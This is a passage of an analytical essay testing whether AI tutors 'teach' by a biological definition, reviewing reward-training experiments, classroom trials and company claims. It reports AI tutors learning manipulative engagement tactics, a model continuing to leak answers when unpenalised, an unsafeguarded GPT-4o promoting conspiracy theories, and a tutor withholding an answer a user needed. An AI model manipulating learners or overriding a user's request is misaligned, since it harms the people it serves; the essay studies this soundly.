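| Computing time | The company, or a user who pays by use | Compare the computing for a whole tutored conversation with that for a direct answer | Tutoring uses resources, whatever its purpose |
| Training reward | The model, in a figurative sense | Score hints and answers by the reward used before tutoring training | The earlier training does not explain the hints |
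| User ratings | The product | Assign students at random to hints or answers and compare their ratings | The hints are not there to please |
| Use | The product, and the company if it sells attention | Count messages and return visits in the same experiment | The hints are not there to hold attention |
| Revenue | The company | Compare subscriptions and advertising income in the same experiment | The company does not yet profit from the hints |

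A loss to one of the three may be a gain to another. Suppose a student pays a flat $20 a month and each conversation costs the company 10 cents in computing. If the student learns so well that she needs 40 conversations a month instead of 60, the company saves $2. If the product were free and earned 15 cents in advertising per conversation, the same tutoring and the same progress would lose the company $1 a month after computing costs.

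The assessment of cost also depends on the period considered. McKay reports in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* that Google offered students in some countries a free year of its premium model when it launched Guided Learning. The company gives up a year of fees, but it may gain customers who stay when the year ends. The free year is a real expense, but like the poacher's grain, it does not show what the spending is for.

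### Reward in place of fitness

The best stand-in for a model's fitness is the reward it receives in training. A behaviour's function is then the effect for which training reinforced it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) similarly define an AI system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training.

It is hard to say when a model forgoes reward, because developers often train it on several rewards in succession. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) explain in *The Assistance Dilemma* that ordinary chat training usually scores one reply at a time for immediate helpfulness. A question whose value becomes clear only several turns later therefore loses reward. If developers then reward the model for tutoring, the same question gains reward, so asking it has a cost only by the standard of the earlier training.

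An animal that teaches loses something now and recovers it later, but the timing of an AI tutor's reward can't show whether it is teaching. In the tutoring experiments described below, the tutor is rewarded only when the whole conversation has ended, whether it gives hints or gives the answer away.

### Solving the problem and teaching it

Training on rewards, or reinforcement learning, allows researchers to measure what a tutor gives up by not telling. In 2025, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 mathematics problems. Another language model played the student. For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations of up to 16 turns. The student model then attempted the problem several times, and further models judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether its help was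 suitable. The reward for a conversation was:

reward = share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if any judge objected, otherwise 0)

The number λ sets the penalty for bad teaching. Suppose students get 90% correct when a tutor tells them the answer and 50% when it gives hints. With λ = 0, the reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.5 for hinting. With λ = 0.75, the reward for telling falls to 0.15, so training favours hints. The two rewards are equal at λ = 0.4, which is how much reward the tutor gives up by hinting when there is no penalty.

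The table below shows the trained tutors' results on 500 new problems. The second column is how much more often the student model solved a problem after the conversation than before it.

| Penalty λ | Improvement in solving (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
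| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| No tutoring training | 11.3 | 29.3% |

Compared with no penalty, the largest penalty eliminated nearly all the leaks but reduced the improvement by 15 points. The results did not change steadily as the penalty increased, perhaps because training varies from run to run. Even the tutor trained with the largest penalty helped the student model more than the untrained tutor did.

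Those 15 points are not all a cost of teaching, because much of what the strict tutor gave up was credit for copying. The student model took its test on the same problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in view. If the tutor had stated the answer, the student only needed to copy it.

In 2026, Macina and colleagues changed the test. After the conversation, the student model attempts a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story, and it can see only what it wrote itself. A placeholder replaces everything the tutor wrote. The reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

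gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student model that goes from 20% to 40% correct has a gain of 0.25. Two other rules set a fixed penalty for any conversation in which the tutor states something false or gives away the solution.

Under this test, telling no longer helped, but the tutor kept doing it. A small version trained without the two rules handed over the solution in 61% of conversations and achieved a gain of 0.23. The version trained with the rules did so in 31% and achieved a gain of 0.25. Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that carries no penalty. The result also means that this tutor gave up no measurable reward by telling less.

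We should be careful with that result, because the test doesn't separate good tutors from bad ones well. Tutors that gave the solution away in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, while every competent tutor produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29. The student model evidently learned a lot from its own attempts. The comparison with and without the rules is also based on one training run of each version.

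Measurements of leaking are no more stable. Macina and colleagues retested the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and found that it leaked the solution in 93% of conversations, against 29.3% in the 2025 study. They used a different judge and counted it as a leak if the tutor made the remaining work trivial. By their measure, the tutor from the 2025 study still leaked in 83% of conversations. A claim that a tutor "withholds answers" therefore depends heavily on who is judging and what they count as a leak.

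Training a model to tutor can also weaken its other abilities. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the model to imitate approved tutoring conversations, its score fell from 86.8% to 79.5% on a test of school arithmetic problems and from 75.4% to 66.0% on a harder mathematics test. One of their tutors trained by reinforcement learning lost less than two points on each. This kind of loss comes from training and remains when the model talks to an expert, whereas the cost clause concerns what a demonstrator loses by giving a particular lesson.

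### Behaviour that the reward does not explain

Macina and colleagues also found that requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% of their largest tutor's moves before training to 21.8% after it, although the reward did not explicitly include such requests. Of the tutor's behaviours, these requests are the strongest candidates for having the function of improving what the student can do later, because that effect is probably what reinforced them.

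Praise and other affirmations hardly changed, from 1.7% to 2.0%. The reward did not depend on them, and the researchers think the tutor inherited them from the original model. By our analogy, such praise has no teaching function, even if it happens to encourage someone. Harmful habits can lack a function in the same way. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet, so a cliffhanger might appear in a tutor's replies even though nobody rewarded it.

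Other tutors are rewarded for encouragement. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor on the average of eight scores, adjusted to a common scale, including accuracy, not leaking answers, adapting to the student and emotional support. The tutor's score for not leaking answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its score for emotional support rose from 90.7 to 93.3. If kind remarks within good hints became more common, it may have been because they were kind, because they kept the student working, or because the hints around them were good. It is hard to tell these explanations apart, and biologists have the same difficulty with the babblers' purr.

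The effect that training reinforced may also not be human learning, since in these experiments it was a simulated student's performance or a judging model's verdict. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) warns that it is hard to know whether tutors developed this way are reliable unless researchers thoroughly check the simulated students. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a simulator based on data from real learners. Expert raters found a tutor trained with it more accurate and better at guiding than one trained with a model merely told to act as a student. Even so, a simulator's score is only indirect evidence that a tutor can teach a child.

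The length of the training episodes also matters. After training, Macina and colleagues' tutor never asked a student to work independently. The benefits of letting a learner work alone appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one. This tutor would keep helping a student who no longer needed it, which would look suspicious by the previous section's standard, even though nobody benefits from the unnecessary help. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained over long periods has more opportunities to manipulate, since no system can make a user addicted in a single step. Training on one short conversation at a time therefore does little to reward a tutor either for stepping back or for making a student dependent.

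Instructions that a developer adds after training, as OpenAI did for study mode, raise a further difficulty because training has reinforced following instructions in general. When the model that Happe and colleagues instructed withholds a solution, the reinforced effect is therefore compliance. Happe and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to stop the model from inventing facts, writing too much and answering too fully. This resembles selection, but they chose wordings based on the model's replies rather than on what students learned.

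### What the companies report

The companies that sell AI tutors can best measure losses in ratings, use or revenue, but their announcements describe only benefits. When OpenAI launched study mode, it published comments from students who had tried it, including one who praised a three-hour session that finally made a difficult concept clear. OpenAI also planned to add goal setting and progress tracking to make the mode "more engaging and helpful". It published no comparison of ratings or use with the mode on and off. Without that comparison, the three-hour session could mean that study mode teaches patiently or that it is good at keeping students engaged.

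Google describes a similar change in *Guided Learning in Gemini* (2025), where Heymans, a Google vice-president, contrasts ordinary Gemini, which gives a physics solution at once, with a mode that breaks the problem into steps and asks open-ended questions. Google found that better instructions alone were not enough, so it trained a family of models for learning, called LearnLM, and built their abilities into Gemini. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* describes the mode as "making you do the work" and says people had been asking for this kind of study companion. Neither page reports that users liked the mode less or left sooner.

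The ratings that Google does report come from teaching specialists, who it says preferred LearnLM to several leading models in simulated lessons. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that a later version gave away the solution in only 0.9% of conversations, but improved their student model's success by just 4.3 points. They suggest it may hold back too much when a student needs direct help. A mode like this could please experts while frustrating students, and only the students' ratings would reveal that cost.

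Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers Learning Mode. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* groups it with study mode as a feature that guides users to an answer rather than simply doing the work for them.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a report on its work with governments that included ratings of ITI, a learning app for students in Estonia. According to a summary in PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), 182 people rated the app at 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score, the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not, was −27.5. The app may simply be awkward to use, so a poor rating does not necessarily reflect a cost of teaching. To show a cost, OpenAI would have to compare these ratings with those that similar students give to a version that answers directly. OpenAI also warns in the report that use and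 satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.

Students can switch off both study mode and Guided Learning, so those who leave them on are probably the ones who like being asked questions. Their ratings could be high even if most students would resent the hints. A company could avoid this bias by assigning the mode at random. It could also get some evidence of resentment from how often students switch the mode off just after asking for an answer.

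### An explanation that costs almost nothing

Computing is the one cost that every AI tutor incurs, and it can be very small. Macina and colleagues counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. In one set of simulated lessons, their largest tutor used about 155 tokens of hidden reasoning and 28 of visible text per turn. The model they started from used about 970 and 43, so five turns from the trained tutor take fewer tokens than one from the original. This was partly by design, since the researchers had reduced the reward for long-winded conversations. But good tutoring can take more turns. The tutor of Chang and colleagues needed 6.9 rounds on average, up from 5.3, despite a penalty on unnecessary ones.

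Suppose the ninth-grader has found both roots of the garden equation and asks why she should ignore −8. The tutor explains in two sentences that w stands for a width and that no garden has a negative width. She understands, and from then on she checks whether her solutions make sense. The explanation took a trivial amount of computing, and neither the product's goodwill nor the company's revenue suffered. If the cost clause requires a noticeable loss, the tutor has not taught her anything.

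The cost criterion wrongly excludes an AI tutor whose two-sentence explanation takes very little computation. A human tutor who gave the same explanation would meet the criterion by spending a minute on it. The model would also have come closer to meeting it on older, more expensive computers, but whether a tutor has taught should not depend on the price of electricity.

Caro and Hauser's definition avoids this result, as it did for the chimpanzee mothers with spare probes, because it doesn't require a cost when the demonstrator gains no immediate benefit. But if the demonstrator is the model, the no-benefit condition is too easy to meet. A model ordinarily receives no reward for a reply once training is over, so the engagement tutor's cliffhanger meets the condition, as does the explanation of the negative root.

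The alternative condition, that the demonstrator gains no immediate benefit, is more useful if we treat the company as the demonstrator. If the company sells advertising, it benefits immediately when the cliffhanger keeps the student at the screen, so the cliffhanger fails. If it charges a flat fee, it gains nothing immediately from explaining the negative root, so the explanation passes. But if it charges for each message, it earns money as soon as the tutor gives a hint, so the hinting tutor fails, even though its hints haven't changed.

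## Does the learner learn? Evidence on AI tutors

Whether an AI tutor meets the cost clause can depend on how its company charges for it. The learning clause avoids this problem. If a student can solve equations in June that she couldn't solve in May, it doesn't matter whether subscriptions or advertising paid for the tutor, or whether the demonstrator is the model, the product or the company. The learning clause therefore has to be the main test for distinguishing AI tutors that teach from those that only keep students busy.

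To satisfy the clause, a student has to perform better later, without the tutor, than she would have if she had never used it. Researchers estimate this difference by giving the tutor to some students at random, withholding it from others and comparing the groups' averages, much as the meerkat experiment compared pups with their siblings.

### Performance, learning and compliance

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone can do during practice, from learning, the change that lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. In controlled experiments, AI help has repeatedly improved work on the task at hand but left later unaided ability flat or lower, although the results vary with the tool's design. Records of AI use can't show this effect, because they capture what people accomplish with the skills they already have. For example,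 a company may know how many algebra problems its users finished but not whether any of them could finish one alone.

Students' own impressions are also unreliable. In a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues with 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only discussed it with a chatbot. Yet the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

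A student may also do what a tutor requires without becoming more capable. Suppose the hinting tutor does not continue until she has checked her answer, and she checks every answer for a month. She may have learned to check, or she may only be complying. Behavioural scientists make a similar distinction between nudges and boosts. A nudge, such as placing fruit at eye level in a canteen, steers people's choices while leaving every option open. A boost, such as a lesson in reading food labels, builds people's competence to choose or act for themselves.

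One can tell the two apart by removing the intervention. If the canteen moves the fruit to a back shelf, its customers will probably return to their old lunches, but people who can read labels will still be able to do so in another shop. The learning clause requires a lasting effect, but a lasting effect is not always a competence. A student who still opens the tutoring app whenever a problem looks hard, a year after the course ended, has acquired a lasting habit.

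A large trial in Tennessee shows that students can do what a tutoring platform requires without clearly learning more. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a mathematics practice platform called NUMI on more than 6,000 middle-school students. Half of the design tested a "mastery" rule, which required students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The rule raised the share who managed three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, and those students attempted 4.62 more questions on average. On a test a week later, the rule by itself had produced no clear gain.

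### Better practice and worse exams

The best-known trial of AI tutoring took place at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes how nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics without AI, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a guarded tutor that withheld answers and drew on guidance from teachers. The students were in grades nine to eleven and had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They then took exams without AI. In the table, 100 is the average grade of the students who never had AI.

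| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Guarded tutor | 227 | No clear difference from 100 |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded tutor largely prevented this harm. Students who used it did more than twice as well during practice as those without AI, but they showed no clear advantage in the exam. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that these students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

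This trial provides no good evidence that the guarded tutor taught students anything beyond what they would have learned by practicing without AI, but the tutor did leave them considerably better off than the plain chatbot did. Under the learning clause, the tutor should be compared with what the student would otherwise have learned, which depends on what she would otherwise have done. For a student who has ChatGPT on her phone, the plain chatbot may be the more realistic comparison.

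There is some evidence that many students do use chatbots this way. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared problems that a student can easily paste into a chatbot with problems about graphs, which are harder to copy. After the release, older students spent less time on the first kind when nobody was supervising them. In later supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about a quarter relative to the graph problems. A drop of that size would take a student from 80% right (odds of four to one) to 75% (three to one). FutureEd notes that this is a single working paper. Because nobody assigned the students to use AI, something else that changed at the time might explain part of the drop.

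Kestin and colleagues reported better results for AI tutoring in university physics in 2025. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) cites that trial among several in which AI tutors matched or outperformed active learning, where students work on problems in class as well as listening. Active learning is harder to beat than private study. However, the gains were short-term, and Hazra and colleagues observe that such results are most likely when the tutor is designed with explicit teaching support. Good results from a carefully built physics tutor don't show that a general chatbot with a few added instructions would do as well.

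### One assistant, six ways of using it

The effect also depends on the learner. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 4.15 points lower, out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in a hundred such experiments.

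The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI probably learned by resolving errors on their own. A meerkat that brings a pup a live scorpion gives it a difficulty to practise on, whereas this assistant removed most of the difficulties.

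Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
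| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The same assistant seems to have helped some people understand Trio and let others work without understanding it. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. The assistant was also a coding aid with no instructions to teach, and the programmers were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible. The experiment is good evidence about people who use AI to get through an unfamiliar task, but weaker evidence about AI tutors.

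Its pilot studies showed how hard it is, in all such research, to keep participants from using AI. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Without such checks, students' scores on an algebra test taken at home may reflect a chatbot's answers instead of what the students know.

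### What the stronger trials found

In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, each pooling the results of many studies. All had reached positive conclusions, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a more selective review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, for the AI Hub for Education. They drew on a repository of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 offered strong evidence of cause and effect. They found that students tend to learn more when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Much of the evidence comes from universities, and no study yet shows whether gains last over long periods.

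The studies with delayed tests have conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later. In a Brazilian trial by Barcaui, 85 business students prepared a presentation with ChatGPT or with conventional resources. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

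The Brazilian students who used ChatGPT also spent much less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for the others. This matters because Caro and Hauser's definition counts learning "more efficiently" as a result of teaching. Suppose, for illustration, that the ChatGPT users had remembered 30 facts and the others 40. The first group would have learned 9.4 facts an hour and the second 6.9. Whether ChatGPT met the learning clause would then depend on whether we compare how much students knew at the end or how quickly they learned it. For a student facing an exam, how much she knows at the end is usually more important, unless she uses the spare hours to learn something else.

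Trials in schools differ mainly in what they compare the tutor with. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI tested Gemini's Guided Learning with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers built it into half of their mathematics lessons, with pupils working in pairs. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google makes the product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result also reflects the combined effect of teacher, partner and software, not the software alone.

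In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial of Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They set Khanmigo to coach students rather than give answers. Students gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year, but there is little reason to credit Khanmigo, because Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains and the students seldom used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

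The NUMI trial isolated the tutor's effect better, because its comparison group used the same platform without AI. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and completed about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, among students under the mastery rule, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher on the question matching the first exercise, though this difference was only marginally significant. They scored no higher on the corresponding question for a topic they had not practised. There was no significant improvement on the delayed test as a whole.

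A trial in Ghana had a very different baseline. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* reports that pupils aged 8 to 14 used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, during study hall. After eight months, their scores on a 35-question test had risen by 5.13 points, compared with 2.12 for pupils without Rori. A quarter of the 637 participants had dropped out by then, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, a larger gain is plausible where pupils have few other sources of help. Hoppitt and colleagues made the same point about chimpanzees and meerkats, whose young differ in how much they could learn without a teacher.

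Students also have to use a tutor before it can teach them anything. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (National Student Support Accelerator, 2026) describes two trials in which 40% to 47% of the students left to work alone never opened the AI platform. If a tutor raised its users' scores by 10 points and 45% of students never used it, the average gain across all students would be 5.5 points. A school needs to know that average before it buys the tutor, but the average understates how much the tutor helps the students who use it.

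### Hints are not the same as teaching

In 2026, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. One group immediately saw the right answer with an explanation, while the other got encouragement, prompts and hints first. The students who saw the answer immediately did better on the test afterwards, although companies that sell AI tutors assume that students learn more from hints than from answers. The students who got hints felt more encouraged and more independent, and reported more mental effort.

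This seems to contradict the Turkish trial, where the tutor that withheld answers did less harm than the plain chatbot. Walker and colleagues point out that the Turkish tutor relied on guidance from teachers, while GPT-5 wrote its own hints. The explanations may also have mattered, since Blasco and Charisi found that Belgian and Spanish high-school students did better with a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution. The tutor that answers the garden problem by showing how to factorise the equation may teach more than its critics expect, especially if the student has already tried the problem.

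These results also affect how we should read tests that grade a tutor's replies without involving students. Hazra and colleagues built SafeTutors, a benchmark of 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It covers 11 categories of risk to learners, such as weakening their ability to judge their own work. In one example, a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor suggests checking by substituting 2 into the equation, while an unsafe one gives the answer, 5, with the full derivation.

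Across 11 language models, the average rate of failures that the benchmark classes as pedagogical was 17.7% in single exchanges and 77.8% in longer conversations, so developers who test only a tutor's first reply could miss most of its failures. Larger models were not consistently safer. But the longer conversations followed scripts in which the student pressed the tutor harder at each turn, so the higher figure does not estimate how often tutors fail with ordinary students. The benchmark's definition of harm is also based on theories of learning. For example, the reply about 3x + 5 = 20 that it classes as unsafe is an immediate answer with an explanation, the kind of feedback from which Cao and colleagues' students learned more.

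### Adapting to the learner and withdrawing help

A good human tutor notices what a student finds hard and helps less as the student improves. Adak and colleagues found that few AI tutors even estimate what a learner knows. The best evidence that adapting helps comes from a five-month Python course for 770 Taiwanese high-school students. Chung and colleagues gave all of them the same GPT-4o tutor, but chose each next exercise for some students based on how they had been working and gave the rest a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The students with adapted exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification exam taken without AI, and beginners benefited most.

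This is strong evidence because the two groups differed only in how the exercises were chosen. It does not show that the tutor's replies adapted, or that the course helped students more than one without AI. Chung and colleagues suspect that the adapted sequence worked by keeping students more engaged rather than by giving them more or harder problems. If they are right, engagement is sometimes a route to learning, so it is harder to count a tutor's efforts to hold attention against it.

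Attempts to time the help better have had mixed results. Rai and colleagues compared a programming tutor that offered hints unprompted with one that waited for a request, and found no significant difference among 90 students. Singh and colleagues gave data science students AI hints about faulty code only after the students had written their own. The students' hints improved, but they scored no differently on the later test than students who had AI immediately or not at all. Fischer and colleagues made some German students wait ten minutes for a chatbot, and those students did worse than students who could use it from the start.

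Rotter and colleagues came closest to testing a tutor that withdraws its help. They divided 105 university students in Spain into three groups for three reading tasks. For one group, a trained system decided whether and when students could use a chatbot. These students outscored the group that could use the chatbot freely, and they judged their own understanding more accurately. They did not score significantly higher than the group with no chatbot. Rationing removed some of the disadvantage of unlimited help, as the guards did in Turkey, but these results do not show that the help taught the students anything.

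Three reading tasks are also too few to show whether help should fade as skill grows. A better trial would run for a school year and compare a tutor that reduces its help as students improve with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Researchers would have to test students several times without a tutor, because a student who has just stopped getting hints may do worse for a while before she does better.

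### What an average gain leaves out

A well-run trial can show that one version of a tutor, in certain classrooms, raised the average score on a certain test by more than a stated alternative did. If the company replaces the model or rewrites its instructions, the result may no longer hold. An average can also hide opposite effects. If a tutor raises half the students' scores by ten points and lowers the other half's by ten, the average gain is zero. In Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained more, while in Taiwan the beginners did.

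Even a reliable gain in algebra doesn't show what else students learned. The hinting tutor and the engagement tutor give the same hints, so each might raise exam scores by five points. Both would then meet the learning clause. But the engagement tutor's students may also have learned to open the app before they finish reading a problem, to expect praise for every line, or to choose the same company's products at work.

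Researchers can measure such effects. Islam and colleagues required some of their 42 undergraduates to answer questions before consulting an AI system. Those students later rated AI as less credible than students who could use it freely did, so the way people use a tool can change how much they trust it. Researchers testing a tutor could also record how long students work on a hard problem before seeking help, and whether they do as well with a textbook or another company's tutor. The final exam shows whether students can manage without the tutor, but not whether they would choose to, because they aren't allowed to use it.

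## Cases the criterion decides wrongly or not at all

Under the repaired criterion, the learner must learn something and the demonstrator must benefit only because the learner benefits. We can usually apply it to an AI tutor by treating the company as the demonstrator, but in some cases it gives a wrong or incomplete verdict, or none at all, even when we know all the facts.

### A good tutor tuned to bring users back

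Suppose the maker of the engagement tutor tries every change on a random half of its students and keeps the changes that raise return visits. Some raise visits because students who understand today's topic come back for the next one, and others because they add cliffhangers. A separate trial shows that the tutor raises algebra scores by five points.

Companies have good commercial reasons to tune products like this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users' ratings are free, unlike paid raters', and that optimising for satisfaction or engagement can increase use of the product.

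This tutor meets the learning clause. It meets the behaviour clause if it gives experts plain answers and saves its hints and cliffhangers for beginners. It meets the cost clause if the company charges a flat fee, but not if it earns money from advertising. The repaired criterion depends on what would happen if algebra were no use to the students. They would stop making the visits prompted by progress but continue making those prompted by cliffhangers. If students now return five times a week and would still return twice, three-fifths of the company's benefit depends on what they gain from learning, and the criterion doesn't specify whether that is enough to count as teaching.

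We can do better by judging messages instead of whole tutors, so that hints count as teaching but cliffhangers don't. But a single message can both help a student learn and keep her using the tutor. "Tomorrow's problem hides the same trick" brings her back, and practising again the next day may be what she needs. In the Taiwanese programming course, the adapted exercises seemed to help mainly by keeping students engaged.

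The best evidence about such messages would be what the company does when its goals conflict. If it keeps a change that raises exam scores but reduces visits, its goal is probably learning. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers the risk of manipulation especially high when a chatbot serves a company's profits and the user wants support. Krook is writing about therapeutic chatbots, but a student who relies on a tutor is in a similar position.

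### A lesson for someone who wanted the answer

A gardener needs edging for the same 40-square-metre garden, and the shop closes at six. She asks the hinting tutor for the dimensions so that she can work out the perimeter, which is 26 metres. The tutor instead asks how she might turn the description into an equation. She learns to factorise a quadratic, but this takes twenty minutes, and the shop closes before she can buy the edging.

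All three clauses hold. The tutor behaved differently from the same model without tutoring instructions, the company charged a flat fee and so earned nothing extra from the lesson, and the gardener learned something she would otherwise never have learned. Under the repaired criterion, however, the verdict on the same lesson depends on who pays. The tutor passes if a college pays the company to improve adults' mathematics and renews the contract only when their mathematics proves useful to them. It fails if the gardener pays for a general assistant, because the company keeps her fee whether or not the algebra ever helps her.

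What happened to the gardener was teaching under either arrangement, but that does not excuse the tutor. A meerkat pup that begs for food and gets a live scorpion has not agreed to a lesson either, but it can't weigh an afternoon's hunger against a lifetime of hunting. The gardener can decide for herself what her time is worth.

People who always take the answer may gradually lose their abilities, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this loss always matters. The paper studies whether conversations with AI leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values, which it calls disempowerment. On its account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. Losing a skill matters when the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and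 act by their own values, and few gardeners need factorisation for that.

The ninth-grader's situation is different, because she is taking a course meant to teach her algebra. In an intermediate case, a student turns on study mode in September, knowing that it will hold back answers, then demands an answer the night before a deadline in November. ChatGPT lets her turn the mode off, which gives priority to her latest wish. A school might prefer a tutor that holds her to her earlier one. The criterion cannot decide between these two approaches, because none of its three clauses mentions what the learner wants.

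### Persuasion by facts

People can also learn from someone who sets out to change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory explained their evidence to a language model, which then argued against it. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, 2,190 believers took part, and their belief fell by an average of 20% for at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

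The journal *Science* has since published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the public dataset contained extraneous rows and the analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the paper described them. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

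In *Just the Facts*, the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the effect and looked for its cause in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. In the first, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale after the standard conversation, by 11.6 when the model was told to inform rather than persuade, and by 9.1 when participants knew beforehand that the model would try to change their minds. It fell by only 3.8 points when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so a warning might still weaken the effect somewhat. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated.

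The conversations meet the behaviour clause, because the model presents this evidence only to people who hold the belief. They also meet the cost clause, since the researchers gained nothing immediately when a participant gave up a theory. It is less certain that they meet the learning clause, because participants rated their confidence in a theory, but nobody tested whether they remembered the evidence or could assess another theory better. Still, the conversations worked much better with evidence than without it, so participants probably learned some facts.

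On the available evidence, the conversations were teaching, but the repaired criterion rejects them because the researchers, like the salaried schoolteacher, would have benefited anyway. They would have had a publishable result even if the new beliefs did the participants no good.

A persuader can use the same method to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version was about equally persuasive in both directions, although a later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Participants who heard the case for a theory rated the model's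 arguments as stronger, and said it gave them more new information, than those who heard the case against. Learners therefore can't rely on their sense of having learned something to tell whether they have been misled.

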